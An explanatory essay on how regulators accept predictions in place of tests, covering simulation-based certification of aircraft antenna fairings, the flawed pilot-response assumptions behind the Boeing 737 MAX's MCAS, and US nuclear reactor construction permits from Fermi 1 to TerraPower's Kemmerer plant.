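Airlines often add antennas to aircraft that regulators have already certified. A large antenna sits on top of the fuselage under a smooth cover, called a radome or fairing. In the practice problem that Bekemeyer and colleagues set, the fairing is about 3 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and 33 centimetres high. They write that companies have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, and cite airflow simulations for the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8.

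The main aerodynamic worry is vibration. Air speeds up over a fairing, and on a fast aircraft this can create shock waves or make the flow separate from the surface. The disturbed air may then shake the fuselage or tail. Rule 25.251 requires manufacturers to demonstrate in flight that every part of the aircraft is free from excessive vibration, up to the highest speed reached in test dives. It also forbids perceptible buffeting in cruise up to the maximum operating speed. The imaginary airliner in the practice problem cruises at 0.85 times the speed of sound, with a maximum operating speed of 0.89 and a design dive speed of 0.96.

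Read literally, the rule would require a new dive test for every large fairing. EASA can instead issue an equivalent safety finding, a decision that another method gives the same level of safety as direct compliance. EASA's 2016 *Equivalent Safety Finding on CS 25.251(b)* only requires the applicant to show that the original flight test results remain valid with the fairing installed. An applicant that cannot show this must repeat the tests.

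EASA's *Vibration and Buffeting* (2024), the current version, lets applicants combine several kinds of evidence. They can compare the fairing with approved designs, simulate the airflow and calculate how the structure would respond. For the vibration requirement, they can also fly the aircraft at lower speeds and extrapolate to the dive speed. Before relying on a simulation, the applicant must compare it with measurements from a similar fairing on a similar aircraft, at speeds up to the dive speed. EASA prefers flight measurements but may accept wind tunnel data. It also wants to agree the test cases in advance, and the analysts must show they are qualified to run the program and interpret the results.

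If the simulation shows no strong shocks or separated flow around the new fairing, EASA also requires the applicant to test the program on another shape known to produce them. A program unable to detect these effects would give the same reassuring result, and validating it only on easy cases would not expose the flaw.

Under the 2016 version, an accepted simulation could replace the dive test, but pilots were still supposed to fly up to the maximum operating speed and check for buffeting. The 2024 version removes the need for that flight too, once EASA has accepted both the validation and the results. The scope remains narrow. EASA rejected Boeing's proposal to cover any external modification that might cause excessive vibration, and the 2024 version covers other fairings only case by case, with EASA's agreement. In the United States, the FAA has drafted an addition to its own guidance on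 analytical methods for the same vibration rule.

Regulators had good reasons to accept simulation here first. The aircraft had already passed its flight tests, and measurements from similar fairings were available for comparison. Much of the airflow around an aircraft in cruise is smooth, which simulations handle well. Air loads also do not usually determine how strong the installation has to be. Bekemeyer and colleagues say that bird strikes, vibration, heat and the possible loss of a fitting are generally more critical, so a moderate error in the calculated air pressure would not normally make the fairing too weak.

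Small changes can still cause problems. EASA says service experience has shown significant interference between antennas on aircraft that carry several. Garcia warns that a local change can affect flutter in a distant part of the aircraft, and lists large antennas among the modifications that typically require a flutter assessment. A fairing that breaks off could also hit the tail.

An applicant that skips the vibration flight tests may still have to do a bird-strike test on the antenna fairing. If a bird could hit the fairing, the applicant has to show that the aircraft could still fly and land safely, either by test or by analysis supported by enough tests. EASA says that analysts cannot easily predict how composites fail in such an impact. The applicant also has to validate its method for calculating air loads with measurements in flight, unless it can show that the method is reliable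 or errs on the safe side.

### How much flight testing simulation can replace

The safety argument for simulation is strongest where the tests are dangerous. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, during a certification test of take-off with one engine at idle. The outer part of the right wing stalled just after lift-off, and all four people on board died. According to Button, US accident investigators concluded that Gulfstream had not checked its planned take-off speeds with a simulation or a physics-based analysis. If it had, it could have recognised that the aircraft would not take off safely at the target speed.

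That does not mean a simulation could have replaced the test. Aircraft close to a stall are among the hardest to simulate, according to Juan Alonso, a Stanford professor and one of the authors of *A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, which NASA sponsored in 2021. He told Button that the most common type of airflow model can differ by 10 to 15 per cent from a more detailed and more accurate one in its prediction of maximum lift. At the stall, the wing produces just enough lift to support the aircraft:

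W = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

Here W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, V the stall speed, S the wing area and C the maximum lift coefficient. Because V is inversely proportional to the square root of C, a model that overestimates maximum lift by 10 to 15 per cent will predict a stall speed about 5 to 7 per cent too low, or 5 to 7 knots too low for an aircraft that stalls at 110 knots. Engineers might still use such a model to identify a planned test speed that is far too low, but a manufacturer could not safely use it to set the minimum speed in the pilots' manual.

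For an aircraft in steady cruise, the more detailed model takes about ten times as much computing as the simpler one and gives the same answer. Manufacturers most need its extra accuracy in extreme manoeuvres, which take even more computing to simulate. Alonso said in 2022 that simulating a complete aircraft in such a manoeuvre would take 10,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

Flutter certification already depends heavily on calculation. Garcia explains that manufacturers of large aeroplanes have to show freedom from flutter at up to 1.15 times the design dive speed, which is faster than test pilots fly. They use analysis supported by ground vibration tests, wind-tunnel tests and flight tests. In flight, pilots raise the speed gradually while engineers measure how quickly vibrations die away. The standard method for calculating air loads is still the doublet-lattice method, because full airflow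 simulation is, according to Garcia, "too heavy". Regulators accept predictions beyond the tested speeds, but they want them to come from a familiar method and to agree with flight measurements first.

Elsewhere, regulators decide case by case. Doeland said in 2022 that virtual tests had begun to replace some physical ones for derivatives of certified aircraft, in areas where the new version resembled the old. Robert Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, expected that analysis could eventually replace half of the conditions manufacturers now test in flight, but in 2025 certification still relied on physical testing.

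Engineering bodies have published guidance on using simulation for certification. In 2021 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a recommended practice for reducing flight tests through modelling. According to Bekemeyer and colleagues, applicants should justify their results despite possible errors and reach the same confidence as with flight tests alone. SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) is aimed mainly at advanced air mobility, which includes electric air taxis. It does not cover structural design, so it would not have helped with the A380 wing.

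For helicopters, *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) starts from each certification requirement and derives what the simulation has to do. Its users make judgements about influence, predictability and credibility. A draft European aerospace standard, *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations*, makes recommendations that depend on how critical the use is. Both approaches let the standard of proof differ between simulations.

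The hardest part is to say what "the same level of confidence" means. Alonso told Button that as a passenger he would want proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Button puts at 99.9999 per cent or better. Suppose someone tried to show by independent trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that an aircraft would meet a requirement 99.9999 per cent of the time. The number of trials without a single failure, n, would have to satisfy

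0.999999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives about three million. Manufacturers do nothing like this today. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the present process contains many uncertainties that nobody has quantified, although decades of experience show that it produces safe aircraft. Advocates of simulation therefore have to match a level of safety that regulators know from its results but have never fully expressed in numbers. Alonso thinks it fair to ask only that simulations be as good as flight tests, which have errors of their own from wind, temperature and small imperfections in the aircraft.

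The practice problem is meant to make the comparison more exact. Participants calculate the loads on the fairing's nine attachment points in eight groups of flight conditions, from normal cruise to the design dive speed. Bekemeyer and colleagues list 21 sources of uncertainty and ask participants to account for ten of them. One is the error from applying test-facility results for a simple bump to a bump on an aircraft. The list leaves out bird strikes and unforeseen problems, which certification normally covers with safety factors or physical tests. Regulators already have approved methods for antenna installations, so the exercise is practice for uses of simulation that lack approved methods. Participants are due to present their results in January 2027.

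## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety analysis with untested assumptions about pilots

The models in the previous two sections predict how metal, dummies and air behave. Manufacturers also have to predict how pilots will behave when something fails, because some failures are harmless only if the crew deals with them quickly. Boeing made such a prediction for its 737 MAX airliner. In two accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and all 346 people on board died.

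### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous version's, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing's response included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

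The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both accident investigations and examined how Boeing had certified this software. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed an angle of attack above a set threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly in normal flight.

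### How a predicted effect becomes a safety requirement

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a system could fail and classify each failure's expected effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. Engineers commonly allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

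Boeing classified unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, expecting effects no worse than reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew. This classification assumed that the pilots would recognise and correct the problem, and the failure could destroy the aircraft if they did not.

A rough calculation shows how much Boeing was asking of the pilots. Suppose MCAS misfired as often as a major failure may, and the aircraft crashed whenever the crew failed to cope. To keep crashes within the limit for catastrophic failures, the share of crews who failed to cope, p, would have to satisfy

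p × 10⁻⁵ ≤ 10⁻⁹

so no more than one crew in 10,000 could get it wrong. To demonstrate that by trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 crews in a row to succeed. No manufacturer tests pilots on that scale, so the safer course is to design a system that depends less on them.

The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that MCAS had no features, such as a comparison between sensors, to limit the effects of a fault. Boeing's own instructions for safe design called for engineers to consider removing a hazard, or adding protection against it, before relying on the pilot.

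The panel also questioned how Boeing had analyzed an MCAS failure that Boeing classified as hazardous, which meant its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions at the time. This relaxed the requirement on the system itself to 1 in 10,000. Boeing took the 1 in 1,000 figure from FAA guidance on flight testing. The panel thought the FAA meant the figure to help engineers choose which conditions to test, not to lower the estimated probability of a failure.

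### Four seconds to respond

Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions about pilots. Crews would readily recognise an unwanted control movement and could counter it with the normal controls. They would not need exceptional skill or strength to do this. They would act immediately to remove any heavy force on the controls, and they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

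The timing came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty. On the two accident flights, the first automatic movements lasted ten and nine seconds. At the same rate they would have come to about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

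The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for failures the pilots were expecting. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and what to do about it, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. The FAA required manufacturers to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so one second was easy to adopt.

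Boeing had some evidence of its own. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The episode appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. A July 2015 Boeing document put the typical reaction time at about four seconds, but added that a pilot who reacted slowly could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

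The slow response in the 2012 test showed that a few seconds of delay could change the classification from major to catastrophic. The test involved an early version of MCAS, and one slow response does not establish how many airline pilots would be slow. The FAA lowers the permitted spine load in simulated seat crashes to allow for scatter between tests. Although Boeing had already seen one slow response, it made no similar allowance for slower pilots.

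### What Boeing left out of the simulator

To test what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column increase and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to the movement whatever its cause. It therefore did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS.

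The cause mattered because a faulty angle sensor also affects other instruments. On both accident flights, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated as the aircraft took off. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, and the crews received alerts about that. All this happened before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. The accident crews therefore had to find the stabiliser problem among several others, while the pilots in Boeing's simulator had only that one obvious problem to solve.

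Boeing had validated its prediction about pilots only for a stabiliser that moved on its own with no other warnings. It then applied the prediction to sensor failures, which were outside what modellers of physical systems call the validation domain. The tests also used test pilots, who were not representative of airline pilots. Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737. The first officer on the second accident flight was a new pilot who had gone straight to the MAX.

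The panel also found that the manual trim wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn it. On the real aircraft, that force rises with speed and with the stabiliser's distance from its proper position, so the simulator could not show how hard the wheel would be to turn if pilots responded late.

Boeing's analysis of combined failures considered only what Boeing took to be the worst case for the angle sensors, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. MCAS made a single false reading far more dangerous, but an engineer looking only at the double failure would not have noticed.

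### More authority, without a new failure analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. The panel's chairman said the change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one.

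The inquiries differ on how far Boeing repeated its safety work. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator after the change and that Boeing kept the same classifications. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the written safety assessment beyond Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented risk or failure analysis for Revision D or E. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing had failed to re-evaluate the system at all. That conclusion is too strong if the NTSB's account is right, but the repeated simulator work still did not include a faulty sensor.

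Boeing said it did not do more because it considered high speed the critical case and judged that several MCAS activations were no worse than one, since the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. In making the second judgment, Boeing relied on its assumption about pilots to dismiss repeated activations, a scenario that would have tested that assumption. The FAA's guidance on seat simulations calls for revalidation even after a change of computer, but Boeing did not keep its assessment of MCAS up to date after a change in what the system could do.

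Some Boeing employees saw the weak points. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot trying to counteract MCAS could end up with the plane badly out of balance. The chief project engineer who had approved the redesign told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

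### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The first of the three flights ended safely. On 28 October 2018, the day before the first accident, the same Lion Air aircraft flew to Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The crew countered several MCAS movements before they noticed a pattern. With advice from a third pilot in the cockpit, they disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches and flew on, turning the trim wheel by hand.

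The captain of that flight did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next day's crew did not know they had been used. On their flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots reversed its effect each time until the last few activations, which they only partly reversed, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

In November 2018 the FAA required the flight manual to include a description of the symptoms and an instruction to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches in March 2019, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the captain had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before the crash the crew appear to have turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated again. The crash killed 157 people.

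Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, behaved as Boeing had predicted. Critics pointed to Lion Air's poor safety record and to the crews' training, and better maintenance might well have prevented the first accident. But a prediction meant to cover airlines worldwide has to allow for differences in training.

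### Disclosure and delegation

The inquiries also found that the FAA had little chance to correct these faults in the analysis. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim function, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737.

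Hours after the redesign of March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the ten-second response, which the company was not required to disclose.

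Under US law, the FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to make safety findings on its behalf. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself and later delegated it to Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

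The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Descriptions of the system were scattered across several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The panel did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use, but it believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

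That seems likely for the reliance on one sensor, which a specialist could have questioned from a clear description. It is less certain for the four-second pilot response, because an FAA engineer who checked Boeing's assumption against the agency's own guidance would have found the same assumption there.

### The defence that Boeing followed the guidance

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the evidence partly supports them. The NTSB found Boeing's assumptions about pilots consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft. The international panel agreed that the company and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards an updated design must meet. Boeing's chief executive at the time defended leaving MCAS out of the manual by saying that pilots needed information for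 flying the aircraft more than details of its systems.

However, the panel asked the FAA to re-examine compliance with several rules, including those on stall demonstrations and the flight manual, and found many instances in which Boeing's development process did not meet the industry standard it had agreed to. The House findings come from one party's staff. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the main technical criticisms do not depend on the report, because the NTSB and the international panel had made them a year earlier.

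Boeing can reasonably cite its compliance with FAA guidance against the charge that it invented a convenient figure for reaction time, but this doesn't adequately answer the criticism that nobody had tested that figure with the alerts a real sensor failure would produce. One of the guidance's conditions for assuming that pilots would respond correctly was that manufacturers design controls and warnings to minimise crew errors, and Boeing had not examined the warnings together.

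### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high-angle event. The FAA also now required simulator training. The redesign made the aircraft less dependent on pilots responding quickly, which was a more reliable remedy than estimating their response times more accurately.

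A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to write rules for manufacturers changing a large aeroplane. A manufacturer would have to assess each significant change using "realistic pilot response times", update the assessment after later significant changes, and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. The law also bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. Under that provision, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's assumptions about MCAS before delegating review of the safety documents.

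In August 2024 the FAA issued a revised rule on system safety assessments, including the main requirement, section 25.1309. The international panel had urged the FAA in 2019 to speed up this revision, which was based on recommendations from 2001. Section 25.1309 sets no standard time for pilots to respond, so its effect on assumptions about pilots depends on the evidence the FAA accepts. The NTSB had asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, including when several alerts sound at once. The panel wanted response times based on scientific studies that allow for surprise, which is hard to reproduce in a simulator when pilots know they are in a test.

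## Reactor construction permits: approval to build before safety is finally shown

Once the FAA had certified the 737 MAX, airlines could fly passengers in it without any further official check on Boeing's assumptions about pilots. A company with a construction permit for a reactor still needs a second approval before it can run the plant, but by then it has spent most of the money. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that problem in 1961, in a case about Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit.

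### The permit for Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on the western shore of Lake Erie. It would use fast neutrons and be cooled by liquid sodium, whereas most power reactors use water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. It was also a "breeder", which would produce about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as it consumed, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

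Engineers had little experience with such reactors, and in November 1955 about half the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had melted during a test. They eventually concluded that the fuel rods had bent as they heated up, moving closer together and speeding up the reaction.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, sent the Detroit application to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts. In June 1956 the committee reported that it knew of no facts showing the reactor to be unsafe at that site. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It wanted a clear demonstration that the larger reactor could not respond to heat as the Idaho one had. It doubted that the planned experiments would provide one before the intended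 opening in 1959 or 1960, and suggested building a smaller test reactor.

The Commission's staff largely agreed with the committee about what was unknown, but they were more optimistic that research would settle it before the plant ran. Commissioner Harold Vance argued that waiting for firm assurance might delay an important programme, and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. The Commission issued the permit on 4 August 1956, over the objection of one commissioner, Thomas Murray. It had refused to give Congress the committee's letter unless Congress kept it confidential, and the public saw the letter only after the permit was issued.

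Three unions, including the United Auto Workers, asked the Commission to withdraw the permit. After hearings that took up much of 1957, the Commission confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. In June 1960 a divided federal appeals court sided with the unions, holding that the Commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The company and the government appealed, and construction continued.

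### What had to be found, and what could wait

The regulation required the Commission to make two safety findings. Before construction, the Commission needed enough information to give reasonable assurance that "a facility of the general type proposed" could be built and operated at the chosen site without undue risk. It also had to be satisfied that the company would supply the missing information later. The final design, the unfinished research and the complete hazards report could wait for the operating licence. Before operation, the Commission had to find that the final design gave reasonable assurance of public safety.

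The Commission openly applied a lower standard at the first stage. It acknowledged that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. But it found reasonable assurance that research would settle the question before the reactor started. The Commission was predicting only that research would give an answer, which could still be no. Neither the Commission nor the Court put a number on "reasonable assurance".

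The Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the wording of the regulation supported the two standards and that the Commission had good reason for them, because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve some problems during construction. He also relied on the history of the law. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company could spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to get permission to run it, and Congress had left the bill unchanged. The Commission had since followed the same procedure for all nine developmental power reactors it had given provisional permits.

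Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He based part of his argument on the text of the Atomic Energy Act, which treats a construction permit as a kind of licence, and on a congressional report, which said that the Commission must grant an operating licence if the company built what the permit described. Douglas concluded that the Commission had to settle safety before construction because it could not do so afterwards.

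His practical objection has lasted longer. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this to the agency's own interests as well as the desire to save the investment: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954, when he proposed and then withdrew an amendment to the bill.

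The majority replied that the law forbade the Commission from considering the company's investment when deciding on the operating licence. The company knew this and was building at its own risk. Before it could run the reactor, it had to submit a full hazards report, and the advisory committee had to investigate and report publicly. The unions could demand a hearing and go back to court. Even then, the company could raise the power only in steps, with a public hearing at each. The Court said it could not assume that the Commission would exceed its powers.

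This answer is legally sound, because courts normally presume that officials will follow the law, but it is weaker as a prediction of how officials behave. A rule against considering money doesn't stop them from feeling the pressure, and the majority did not address Douglas's point that an agency also wants to avoid embarrassment over a plant it allowed. At Fermi 1, some of the momentum behind the plant came before construction. In June 1956, more than a month before the Commission voted on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August.

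In 1974 Congress removed one source of the pressure by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission and giving reactor licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no duty to promote reactors.

### How the reactor turned out

Construction exposed several problems, as the majority had expected. In August 1959 sodium exploded during a cooling system test in a gravel pit away from the site, injuring dozens of people. Other tests showed that the fuel pins would last only a third as long as the designers had predicted and could swell and obstruct the coolant. The company had to delay construction to deal with the swelling, and started the reactor in August 1963 at very low power.

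On 5 October 1966, as the operators were raising the power, some of the fuel overheated and melted. They shut the reactor down, and no radioactive material escaped from the containment building. After draining the sodium, investigators found loose metal at the bottom of the reactor vessel. It came from zirconium plates, missing from the drawings, that engineers had added in 1959 to stop melted fuel from burning through the vessel. Two of the plates had broken off and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core.

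The accident doesn't settle who was right in 1956, because the advisory committee had worried mainly about how the reaction would respond to heat, not about a blocked coolant channel. Tests on a smaller reactor might have resolved that concern without revealing anything about the plates, which the designers had not yet thought of. But the accident exposed a weakness in the second decision: the Commission had licensed a reactor that no longer matched its drawings, much as one of the seat companies had modelled an out-of-date design.

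The gradual increase in power, one of the safeguards the majority listed, probably helped. The reactor was well below full power when the fuel melted, so there was less heat to remove.

The company repaired the reactor and restarted it in 1970, by which time the plant had cost $132 million. The estimate in early 1958 had been $70 million, already double the original figure. In August 1972 the Commission refused to extend the operating licence, and the company shut the reactor down for good.

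### Have regulators refused finished plants?

That refusal came after the plant had run for several years, so it is not quite the case Douglas had in mind. Refusals of newly built American power reactors have been very rare. The best-known example came in January 1984, when an NRC licensing board refused the Byron plant in Illinois an operating licence because it lacked confidence in the quality of some contractors' work. The plant got its licence later that year, after further hearings.

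In 1982 the NRC halted safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of poor quality control, and the owners eventually converted the nearly finished plant to burn coal. In 1989 the NRC granted a full-power licence to the finished Shoreham reactor on Long Island, but it never went into commercial service. The state and county governments opposed the plant and would not take part in evacuation plans.

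This record fits both Douglas's prediction and a more favourable explanation. Inspectors visit a plant throughout construction, and a company that wants a licence will usually fix the problems they find, so there may be few good reasons left to refuse by the final decision. Zimmer gives that explanation some support, because the NRC stopped work there before it had to decide on an operating licence, even though the plant was nearly complete and the owners had already spent most of the money. To show that momentum had distorted decisions, a critic would have to identify plants that the NRC approved once built but would have rejected on paper, which can't be done by counting refusals.

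### The findings a permit needs today

The rule at issue in 1961 survives, in a more detailed form, as section 50.35 of the federal nuclear regulations. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, the NRC may issue a permit for an incomplete design if it finds that:

1. the applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria, and has identified the major features that protect the public;
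2. the applicant will supply the remaining technical information in its final safety analysis report, and that information can reasonably wait until then;
3. the applicant has described any safety features that still need research, and will carry out a research programme reasonably designed to resolve the open questions;
4. there is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest completion date in its application, and that it can build and operate the plant at that site without undue risk.

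The version of the rule that the Court considered required applicants to list the missing information and say roughly when they would produce it. The present version adds a research programme and a deadline. An NRC official reviewing an application has to judge both the reactor and whether the proposed experiments could resolve the safety question in time. The advisory committee had raised that doubt about the experiments for Fermi 1.

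A permit does not approve the safety of any part of the design unless the applicant asks for this and the NRC includes the approval in the permit. An applicant that asks gets more certainty about the second decision but has to finish that part of the design earlier. The NRC can also require regular reports on the research.

### Settling the design first: Part 52 and Vogtle

The NRC's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) added another licensing route, Part 52 of the agency's regulations, with three kinds of approval. A company can get a site approved before choosing a reactor, a designer can have a standard design certified once for use at many sites, and an owner can get a combined licence that covers construction and, subject to conditions, operation. The NRC explained in *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) that it wanted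 to resolve safety and environmental issues early and to make plants safer and more reliable by standardising them.

A combined licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion. A criterion might set the minimum flow of water that a finished cooling pipe must deliver. The company performs these checks as it builds. The law requires the NRC to find that the criteria are met before the plant can operate, according to FindLaw's *Construction permits and operating licenses*.

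Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first reactors built and started under this system. Both use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, which the NRC had already certified. The NRC granted their combined licences in February 2012. In August 2022 it found that unit 3 met its acceptance criteria, and the operators loaded fuel that October. It made the same finding for unit 4 in July 2023, and the operators loaded fuel in August.

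In 2021 NRC inspectors found that workers at Vogtle unit 3 had not kept some safety-related electrical cables properly separated, so that one fault might have disabled backup equipment. Southern Nuclear, which operates the plant, had to correct the work. A check of the finished plant against its approved design might also have caught the undocumented plates at Fermi 1.

Part 52 partly addresses Douglas's concern. The NRC chooses the criteria before the company has spent most of its money, so officials can't quietly accept a lower standard at the end. They can still change the requirements openly, and the NRC approved many licence amendments while Vogtle was under construction. They also have to judge whether the plant meets each criterion, with billions of dollars at stake.

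Part 52 depends more on prediction than the two-step process does. The acceptance checks can show that the plant matches the approved design, but not that the designer calculated a serious accident correctly, because nobody stages one at the finished plant. If the calculation is wrong, the plant could meet every criterion and still be unsafe. The NRC therefore needs good evidence for the accident models before construction, so Part 52 suits designs that are complete and well tested. A company with research still to do will usually prefer a construction permit.

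### The permits of 2023 to 2026

Developers of new reactor types have returned to the two-step route. In December 2023 the NRC allowed Kairos Power to build Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. In 2024 it issued a permit for two more, called Hermes 2. Kairos plans to learn from these reactors before it builds larger commercial plants. The advisory committee recommended a similar approach for fast reactors in 1956.

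TerraPower is building at commercial scale straight away. On 4 March 2026 the NRC authorised a construction permit for its Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, a sodium-cooled fast reactor like Fermi 1. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), the reactor will produce 840 megawatts of heat. The sodium will transfer this heat to molten salt, which the plant can store in tanks and use to make steam when electricity demand rises. The tanks and turbines are separate from the reactor so that a fault in them should not affect its safety.

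The heat exchangers that connect the two halves of the plant are one of the largest uncertainties. Sodium and salt both flow through them and could react chemically if they mixed. TerraPower's subsidiary intends either to design the exchangers so that this cannot happen or to show that any credible leak would be negligible, but it has not finished the research needed to do either. The NRC's permit requires annual research reports, partly to find safety problems before the company applies to operate the plant.

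Sodium fires are another open issue, because sodium reacts with air, water and concrete. The NRC's commissioners asked whether existing fire standards were suitable. The staff and the company replied that the standards were good enough for a construction permit, and the staff said detailed fire protection would depend on the final design.

The NRC made all the findings in section 50.35 and stressed that it was not approving the design. Its decision is easier to defend than the one in 1956 because the advisory committee supported the permit this time, other sodium-cooled fast reactors have run since Fermi 1, and the company has named the unresolved problems and must report on them. However, the commissioners reviewed whether the staff's work was sufficient rather than examining the application afresh. They would not second-guess the staff's technical findings unless they found the work incomplete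 or badly explained.

Momentum also looks different at Kemmerer because the U.S. Department of Energy is helping to pay for it as a demonstration project. In 1961 the majority stressed that the company was risking its own funds. Refusing Kemmerer an operating license in the 2030s would waste public money and embarrass another part of the government.

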